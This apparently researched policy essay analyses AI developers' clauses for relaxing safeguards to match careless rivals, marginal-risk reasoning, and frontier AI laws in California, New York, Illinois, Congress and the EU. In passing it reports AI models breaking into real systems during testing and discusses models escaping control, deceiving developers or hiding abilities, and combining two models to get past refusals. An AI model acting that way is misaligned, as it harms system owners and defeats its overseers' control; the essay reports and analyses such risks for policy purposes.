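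Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund also worried that some might copy the weaker commitments without the Risk Reports. They thought Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argued that if Anthropic believes no company can solve the problem alone, it should be campaigning harder for binding rules. The policy requires Anthropic to report on that campaigning only when it has judged the industry's risk to be high and decided to go ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small.

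## Whether matching a less careful rival leaves total risk unchanged

Companies that reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival is careless rely on an argument in three steps:

1. A rival's model can already help someone cause a certain harm, and its safeguards are weak.
2. Anyone who wants to cause that harm can use the rival's model, so another company's safeguards prevent little of it.
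3. That company can therefore relax its safeguards without adding much to the total risk.

Williams and colleagues find it intuitively reasonable for a company to match a less careful rival, since the safeguards it would drop cost money and might not make the world noticeably safer. They object that total risk stays the same only under conditions that often fail, and that a company can rarely check whether those conditions hold.

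### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose that once a company releases a new model, the chance of a major biological attack in the next year is 3%. The model's marginal risk depends on which baseline the company compares that 3% with.

| Baseline | Chance of an attack under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
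|---|---|---|
| A world without AI models | 1.0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| A world with only the best models of 2023 | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| The company's own previous model | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| A rival's latest model | 2.9% | 0.1 points |

All four results are correct, but the model looks twenty times safer in the last row than in the first.

Companies have a good reason to measure marginal risk. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate the 3% with much confidence, but researchers can test how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. These studies usually compare the model with an internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The size of the original risk still matters, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than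 a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate baselines without modern AI from those that include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers' safety policies didn't consistently specify which kind they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools.

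A fixed baseline has a drawback too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become much cheaper since 2023, a developer who compares today's risk with that of 2023 would attribute to the model danger that the equipment causes. The developer can avoid this by holding only the AI models in the baseline at their 2023 level and updating everything else.

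Other industries assess marginal risk, but they seldom use a careless competitor as the baseline. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the comparison is with good practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They found similar reasoning in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add relatively little risk, but those laboratories work under strict outside oversight.

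### What the company has to find out

Before relaxing a safeguard, a company has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether the change would raise total risk. Williams and colleagues describe how each judgement can go wrong.

The company may overestimate the rival's capabilities if it relies on research papers and press releases, which can exaggerate a model's performance or report tests that are not comparable. Developers have sometimes worked together on evaluations, which gives better evidence, but a careless rival has little reason to cooperate.

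A company may also underestimate its rival's safeguards. Developers keep some safeguards confidential, and others may not be visible in a model's behavior. Companies can also achieve similar protection by different methods, so a rival that lacks a familiar filter may still be as well protected. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

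To judge the effect on total risk, the company needs to decide how large an increase is too large. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every developer it assessed below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. A company that has not defined acceptable risk for its own models can hardly say what increase across the industry would be meaningful.

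A decision that depends on three judgements can be unreliable even if each judgement is fairly reliable. If a company has an 80% chance of being right on each one, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. The errors are probably also biased, because a company under commercial pressure saves money by concluding that its rival is both dangerous and badly protected.

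### Whether attackers would switch models

The argument assumes that someone planning a biological or cyber attack would use the rival's model instead. Misuse risk stays unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

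Attackers differ in how much they know about other models and how easily they can switch to one. A well-funded group will probably find the least protected model. A novice may ask the assistant already on their phone, and developers design many of their weapons safeguards with novices in mind. If the assistant's maker removes a filter because experts could get help elsewhere, the novice gets help they might never have found. Switching to an open-weight model can also take computing power and technical skill.

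*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether attackers gain from using two models. It paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that seldom refuses. The capable model did the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker model did the easier, harmful parts. On 300 requests for computer code with deliberate security flaws, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. The capable model from that pair also wrote the test requests, and a different AI model graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors could not easily explain so large a gap.

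A defender of matching could cite this result as partial support, because the capable model's refusals did not prevent the misuse. But the method worked only because the harmful parts were easy enough for the weaker model. If they are too hard for it, the capable model's refusals may be the last obstacle, and relaxing them would remove it. Jones and colleagues also advise developers to keep testing a model after release, because any new model from another company could make it more dangerous. On this view, a rival's careless release gives a company reason to recheck its safeguards and perhaps strengthen them.

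The argument for matching is strongest when a rival has released the weights of an equally capable model and many people know how to run it cheaply. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as allowing a developer to compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect its weights. They found it less clear whether the developer may do the same for its other safeguards.

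### Accidents and the number of users

Accidents are harms from a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend, such as giving dangerous medical advice or assisting a suicide attempt. The victims use whatever product they have rather than looking for the least protected model, so weaker safeguards do more harm when a company has more users.

Suppose a careful company has 100 million users and 5 serious accidents a year per million users. Its careless rival has 10 million users and 20 accidents a year per million. Together they cause 500 + 200 = 700 accidents a year. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises to 2,000 + 200 = 2,200, although the rival has changed nothing.

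The careful company might answer that strict safeguards will drive its users to the rival. That does not justify full matching in this example, because the total would reach 2,200 only if every user left. A partial relaxation is easier to defend. If the company could keep all its users by allowing 10 accidents per million, the total would be 1,200. Strict safeguards would lead to a higher total only if more than a third of the company's users moved to the rival, so the company would need good evidence that it was about to lose that many.

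### Loss of control

The idea that one dangerous model can substitute for another makes little sense when the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, because a model can malfunction without an attacker choosing it over another. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk in a world without language models, estimated partly from historical frequencies, and notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

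Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the two risks are independent. The chance that neither model causes one is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the total risk is 1.99%. If one company's safeguards kept its own risk to 0.1%, the total would be about 1.1%. Matching its careless rival therefore adds nearly 0.9 percentage points to the total.

The risks may not be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods. If the two models could fail only together, the total would stay at 1%. But Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code. Events in 2026 suggest that one company's failure does not replace another's. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging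 Face's systems, Anthropic said it had evidence that its own models had breached real-world systems during testing.

When the total risk is already very high, one more model does add less. A reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave an example in which a third developer raises the total risk only from 86.4% to 89.28%. That increase is still 2.88 percentage points, nearly three times the entire risk from one model in the two-company example. *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Another badly run laboratory nearby would not make that one safer. The post objects that marginal risk, once it becomes a standard concept, "justifies unacceptable risk-taking".

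### Repeated small increases

A company might estimate every risk correctly and still contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose risk starts at 100, the industry treats a 10% rise over the latest baseline as acceptable, and five companies in turn use the full allowance.

| Round | Baseline | Total afterwards | Rise over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 21% |
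| 3 | 121 | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 133 | 146 | 46% |
| 5 | 146 | 161 | 61% |

Every company stays within its limit, yet the total rises by 61%. If the baseline were fixed at 100, the second company would already have exceeded its allowance.

This is the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about in June 2025. Three months earlier, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* had warned that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". It singled out open-weight models, and called it bad policy for a developer to justify each such release by comparing it with the last. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises the concern that absolute risk could rise across the industry undetected.

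The total need not grow this fast. Companies may not use the whole allowance, and better vaccines or more secure software could reduce the risk between releases. But knowing whether that is happening requires measuring the total, which no developer is responsible for doing. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

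### The effect of staying more protective than the rival

OpenAI promises that if it relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, they will remain more protective than the rival's. This prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. Suppose company A blocks 99% of dangerous requests and company B blocks 60%. If each could drop slightly below the other, A might fall to 59%, B to 58%, and so on. Under OpenAI's condition, A must stay above 60%, so it might fall only to 61%. B could not then cite A as a reason to relax, because A would still block more dangerous requests than B.

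However, A would let through 39 of every 100 dangerous requests instead of one. If a third company then released a comparable model that blocked only 20%, A and B could both lower their blocking rates to 21% and still be more protective than the newcomer. The least careful company therefore sets the minimum for everyone. Williams and colleagues note that one such company could trigger a rapid decline as others try to avoid a competitive disadvantage.

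OpenAI's other main condition is that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This could stop A from lowering its safeguards that far, but only if A judged the overall risk correctly. A fixed minimum, such as blocking at least 95% of dangerous requests, would be easier to check and would not fall when a careless company entered the market.

### Responsibility when others would have caused the harm anyway

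A company may sometimes be right that its safeguards would have changed nothing. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. None of the mines protects its workers. Each owner can truthfully say that exposure at the other four would have made the worker ill anyway, although the five together caused the disease.

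Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face a similar legal risk, though they did not do a full legal analysis. A company that weakened a safeguard it had introduced would have an especially weak defense, because it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Excusing a risk because rivals already pose it becomes a bigger problem if companies also count the risks they expect rivals to pose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes marginal risk analysis as taking account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One developer may be unable to prevent the risks another poses. But if five developers all reason this way, each treats the other four's risks as unavoidable,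 while a government that could regulate all five would not have to accept any of those risks.

### The danger of a lone pause

Keeping strict safeguards could also raise total risk if it causes careful developers to fall behind, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Williams and Freund, who criticised parts of Anthropic's policy, consider this collective action problem real. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a simplified AI race took more risks when they were behind, which provides some experimental support.

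This argument is better than the claim that a developer's own safeguards make no difference, but it doesn't justify relaxing every safeguard. A year-long pause could make a developer lose its lead, whereas a misuse filter uses some computing power and annoys some customers, so a company that wants to relax the filter has to show that the filter itself is making it fall behind. Anthropic's current policy is consistent with this distinction, because the company promises to keep its existing weapons filters whatever its rivals do, and makes more expensive measures conditional on what rivals do.

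Developers also appear able to withstand short delays. Axios reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August 2026, though it also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. This is weak evidence of whether a developer could survive a much longer pause. Williams and colleagues note that a good safety record can also benefit a company commercially, since it may attract customers and staff and prepare the company for future regulation.

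Developers could avoid much of the dilemma by slowing down together. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. The company has promised more specific proposals.

### Matching a more careful rival

A company can also promise to match a rival's better safeguards, and Anthropic has done so for those it could match at similar or lower cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to make similar commitments to support a "race to the top". In the loss-of-control example, if one company cut its model's risk from 1% to 0.1% and the other did the same, the total risk would fall from 1.99% to about 0.2%.

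Mistakes about a rival are also less dangerous when a company promises to match stronger safeguards than when it allows itself to match weaker ones. If it overestimates a rival's safeguards, it may spend money on protection the promise did not require, whereas underestimating them and relaxing its own exposes the public to more risk. Evidence of stronger safeguards should also be easier to find, because developers have a reason to show them to customers and regulators, while a careless developer has a reason to hide its practices.

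## What frontier AI laws make enforceable

A clause that lets a developer match a careless rival has legal consequences once a law requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. California has had such a law since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones. Legislators in California and New York first passed a stricter rule forbidding developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk, but neither governor let it take effect.

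### California's two bills

An April 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, combined safety duties with a public cloud platform for "fostering equitable innovation". That August, legislators softened the duties, partly at Anthropic's suggestion. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. They also limited most fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

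The bill they passed still placed substantial requirements on developers. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to check whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

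Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. The central duties of SB 53 are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, but nothing in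 the section forbids a release. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders".

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's bar on release, duty of care and audit, which were the parts most likely to delay a product. Concern for industry explains that choice better than Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 singled out large models. SB 53 still singles them out, since it keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies most of its duties only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

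In the findings of the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". This wording keeps a trace of the duty of care, but the attorney general cannot fine anyone for ignoring a finding.

A good argument for the narrower law is that it is easier to enforce. Under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a model's risk was unreasonable, with little data because such catastrophes had never happened. Proving that a company skipped a test it had promised to run is much easier. A report that Newsom commissioned after the veto also emphasised transparency and incident reporting, which would give later legislators better evidence. But the report also described outside assessment as valuable, and SB 53 lets each developer decide how much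 of it to use.

### New York's bar on release

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The National Law Review explained that the act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An earlier version would also have required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

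Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that negotiators dropped the ban on release. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with duties very close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the state also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

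| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

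A developer that spent $500 million on computing power to train a model could have faced a first fine of up to $50 million under SB 1047, fifty times the limit in SB 53.

Hochul said the New York law built on California's and created a unified benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. New York matched California by dropping its ban on releasing models it considered too dangerous and settling for the weaker duty to publish a framework. Uniform rules save companies legal work, but New York could have kept the ban without creating a conflict, because a developer could have published the framework California requires and also withheld a model that New York considered too dangerous.

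New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report incidents much faster and pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department can write regulations and, according to MultiState, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Those powers could give New York better information, but they do not restore the bar.

### Audits in Illinois

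Illinois added an outside audit in July 2026 with SB 315, a law that otherwise resembles the other two. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance and internal controls. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

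Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that most of the state's law takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to meet its framework and audit duties.

The audit also covers only compliance with the part of the law on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor can therefore report that a developer ignored its own policy, but does not have to decide whether the policy is good enough. A developer may pass the audit after weakening its safeguards in response to a careless rival, if its policy allows this.

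Even so, an auditor could find uses of such clauses that outsiders would otherwise miss. If a developer reported only that its model fell below a threshold, an auditor with access to the internal assessment could see which rival model the developer had compared it with, and whether anyone had tested the rival.

### When the developer writes the rule

California and New York can fine a developer for not following its own framework. An exception in the framework therefore limits what each state's attorney general can enforce.

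Suppose a developer promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks 95% of requests for weapons help, then releases a model with a filter that blocks 70%. The attorney general can show a breach with the test result alone. If the framework makes an exception when a competitor has released a comparable model with weaker protection, the attorney general may also have to show that no such model existed, or that the developer did not follow its own procedure for checking. Much of that evidence belongs to the competitor, which is not accused of a violation.

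How much an official can check then depends on the wording of the exception. Under OpenAI's clause, an official could at least check whether the company has made the required public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind's abandoned 2025 wording, under which its protocols "may depend" on what others adopted, would have left almost nothing to check.

A developer can also change its framework, but in both states it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days of making it. It could loosen a safeguard on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new wording at the end of the month. An attorney general could argue that the published framework still applied on 2 June, but the California section does not settle the point.

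These laws penalise developers for breaking their promises but set few standards for how strong those promises must be, which gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises only to take "appropriate measures" has far fewer ways to break the law than one that publishes ten precise commitments. Legislators limited this problem by listing the subjects a framework must cover, and New York requires the developer to describe its methods "in detail", though a method described in detail can still be weak.

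Developers who write their own rules can adopt a better test without waiting for the legislature, and their engineers are more likely to follow a procedure they helped to design. A legislature could keep these advantages and still prevent the worst exceptions by setting a few minimum safeguards that no framework may weaken and leaving the rest to developers.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

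In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

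OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. The company said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy and was confident it had complied with the law. A critic at the advocacy group Encode found the wording clear and complained that OpenAI had not updated it before the release.

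The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the complaint produced no public ruling at the time on whose reading was right. The Midas Project could not force a ruling. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties in California, and that New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework but has no rule for when that framework is unclear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract, and a judge may hesitate to fine a company under a text with two plausible meanings. SB 53's defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI may have been sincere about what it meant, but sincerity alone should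 not have excused a breach.

The disputed condition concerned the model's autonomy. A clause about competitors would be even harder to interpret. OpenAI could test how long GPT-5.3-Codex worked unaided, but it would have to judge largely from the outside whether a rival's safeguards were "comparable" to its own.

### Separate documents for the law

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by publishing one document for legal compliance and another for its voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. OpenAI published a legal compliance document in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's complaint.

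Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its voluntary policy dropped the promise to pause. If the compliance framework did not also contain that promise, the attorney general could not have enforced it even before the rewrite, and dropping it removed no legal obligation.

SB 53 applies in part to the voluntary policy, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. Anthropic could break the law by claiming to have a safeguard that did not exist, even if the claim appeared only in the voluntary policy. Openly withdrawing a promise is different, because it does not mislead anyone about the company's current practice.

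Companies have a reasonable motive for keeping their voluntary policies separate from the documents that legally bind them. If every published goal became enforceable, their lawyers would delete the ambitious ones. Anthropic could hardly publish a safety roadmap with some goals it expects to miss if it were fined for each miss. But readers need to know which document binds the company, and a customer who reads only the voluntary policy may think the law protects more than it does.

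### The FRONTIER Act's test of acceptable risk

U.S. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into a separate bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would set national duties for frontier developers. Obernolte said regulation must keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

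The bill keeps the June draft's definition of acceptable mitigation, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This burden test is unusual because it applies to the whole model rather than to each safeguard. For example, a model might have expected benefits of $300 billion and a 2% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. If a $1 billion safeguard cut that chance to 1%, it would save an expected $50 billion, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would strongly favour it. The bill's definition would not require the safeguard, because the model's expected benefits already outweigh its risk without it.

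The bill also sets no baseline for measuring a model's benefits. If a rival already sells an equally capable model, many users would get the same benefits without the new one. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds should count benefits the same way, but the definition doesn't require this. The developer could claim the full value of its model to medicine and software while attributing most of the danger to its competitors.

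The bill's definition of catastrophic risk counts help with a weapon only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". As with Meta's threshold, a developer might be able to argue that its own model poses no catastrophic risk of that kind because a rival's public model already gives the same help.

New York's law avoids this problem because it counts any "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon and excludes only information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion further down. A judge might well conclude that Congress did not want rivals' models to count, since the limit on the exclusion would otherwise have very little effect. That is probably the better reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by repeating "other than a foundation model" in the first clause.

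Developers' frameworks, outside assessments and emergency orders would all depend on the definition. The availability wording applies only to weapons, so it would not excuse a model that carries out cyberattacks without human oversight or evades its developer's control.

### Who would have to comply

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on new models and on serious incidents |
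| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Follow a published framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Licensed assessors judge whether mitigation is acceptable |

A company that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would avoid the outside judgement on whether its mitigation was acceptable. Low revenue is a reason to spare a start-up some paperwork, but it doesn't make AI development on that scale less dangerous.

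The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security could raise but not lower the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. If better methods let developers use only 10²⁵ operations to train a model as dangerous as those already covered, only Congress could extend the law to it. Yet the bill requires the under secretary to set thresholds that cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible without the power to lower them. The under secretary must also consider how a change would affect the companies concerned.

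The restriction protects small developers from an agency that keeps extending its reach, and a threshold that never rose would cover more of them as computing power became cheaper. But New York's office can recommend tightening or loosening the state's law every year, and Congress could allow reductions subject to its approval.

### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

The bill would require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, as state laws do. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million per day.

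For a very large developer, the bill adds a licensed assessor, which must report at least every six months. If the assessor finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends a change, such as a stronger filter, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether that would be enough. The government can fine the developer for refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting the facts, but not for leaving the safeguards inadequate, so a developer can fail the benefit test, the most important standard in the bill, without being fined.

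Other parts of the bill would still put pressure on the developer. It must publish the assessor's report with limited redactions, and customers and investors would read it. The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The assessor also has a reason to be strict, because it can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But the developer chooses the assessor, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the assessor only for wilful misconduct.

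The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could use them to forbid clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards to match a careless rival's. No state law in force gives an official such a clear opportunity. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes these requirements as binding on frameworks, but the July bill does not list them among the conditions a framework must satisfy. Unless Congress corrects this, a developer might argue that only the listed conditions bind it.

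The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. This preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's freeze on state laws, but it has no end date. A state might still be able to forbid the release of unreasonably dangerous models, because such a ban is not clearly a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill could therefore displace the mild state laws but still allow this strict duty, which both governors turned down.

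Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the preemption and the lack of a route for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections, while under the July bill an employee could report an incident confidentially but might lose their job for it. Employees may be the only people who know why a developer decided that a rival was careless, so leaving them unprotected would make exceptions harder to police. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI was more positive, praising the narrower preemption and "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

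The July wording may change. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### The proof needed to block a model

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives officials the power to block a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

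This power has no burden test, so the secretary would not have to compare the risk with the model's benefits or show that milder measures would fail, as the Environmental Protection Agency had to for asbestos. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard the government can meet more easily than the old chemicals law's requirement of substantial evidence.

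The main uncertainty is what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, the secretary could block a model that poses such a risk today even if nobody expects an attack for years. A developer would argue that the harm itself must be close, because the orders are meant for emergencies. Under that narrower reading, the secretary might have to wait for signs of an actual attack, which could be too late if anyone can already download the model's weights.

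The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans but leave the government with no other tool if a court read "imminent" narrowly.

Senate negotiators are working on a different bill. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block models it judges unsafe, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge the government's decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators, led by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how far the blocking power should go or who would run the safety tests. The design duty would restore something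 like the duty of reasonable care that California dropped. It may still be weaker than a ban on release, because a developer could comply by trying hard to prevent catastrophic risks, even if it failed.

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. Anthropic said the bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

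| Proposal | What the government must show | When a court becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An imminent catastrophic risk, as found by the commerce secretary | After a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under discussion | When the company challenges the decision |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the government can block the model |

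Anthropic's bill and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same standard and differ mainly in whether officials must go to court before suspending a release. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights on Friday and officials learn of a serious danger on Wednesday, a provisional order could stop the release in time. A judge might also act within two days, but would need evidence that officials may not have finished gathering. The argument for going to court first is that a secretary could abuse emergency powers to punish a company the administration dislikes, and a wrongful 45-day suspension could do a developer lasting damage. A compromise would let officials suspend a release for a few days and then require a judge's approval to continue.

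### The EU code of practice

The EU gives regulators stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Developers can show that they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree not to proceed with a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

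The EU's code allows developers a limited comparison with others. It exempts a model from the security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's exception for security rests on similar reasoning, but regulators can check the EU's condition more easily because they can download the open model and test it themselves.

A developer can also do less work on a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that has already been fully assessed. But the developer must know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards. It will rarely know that much about a rival's closed model, so it will mostly compare the new model with its own earlier ones.

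The code is less clear about misuse filters and other safeguards, as Williams and colleagues found. A signatory could try to include rivals' models in its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify those criteria to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for evidence and fine the developer if it finds a breach of the Act. A Californian developer that puts the same exception in its framework has to publish it, but does not need any official to accept the reasoning.

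## What happens to qualifiers as the stakes rise

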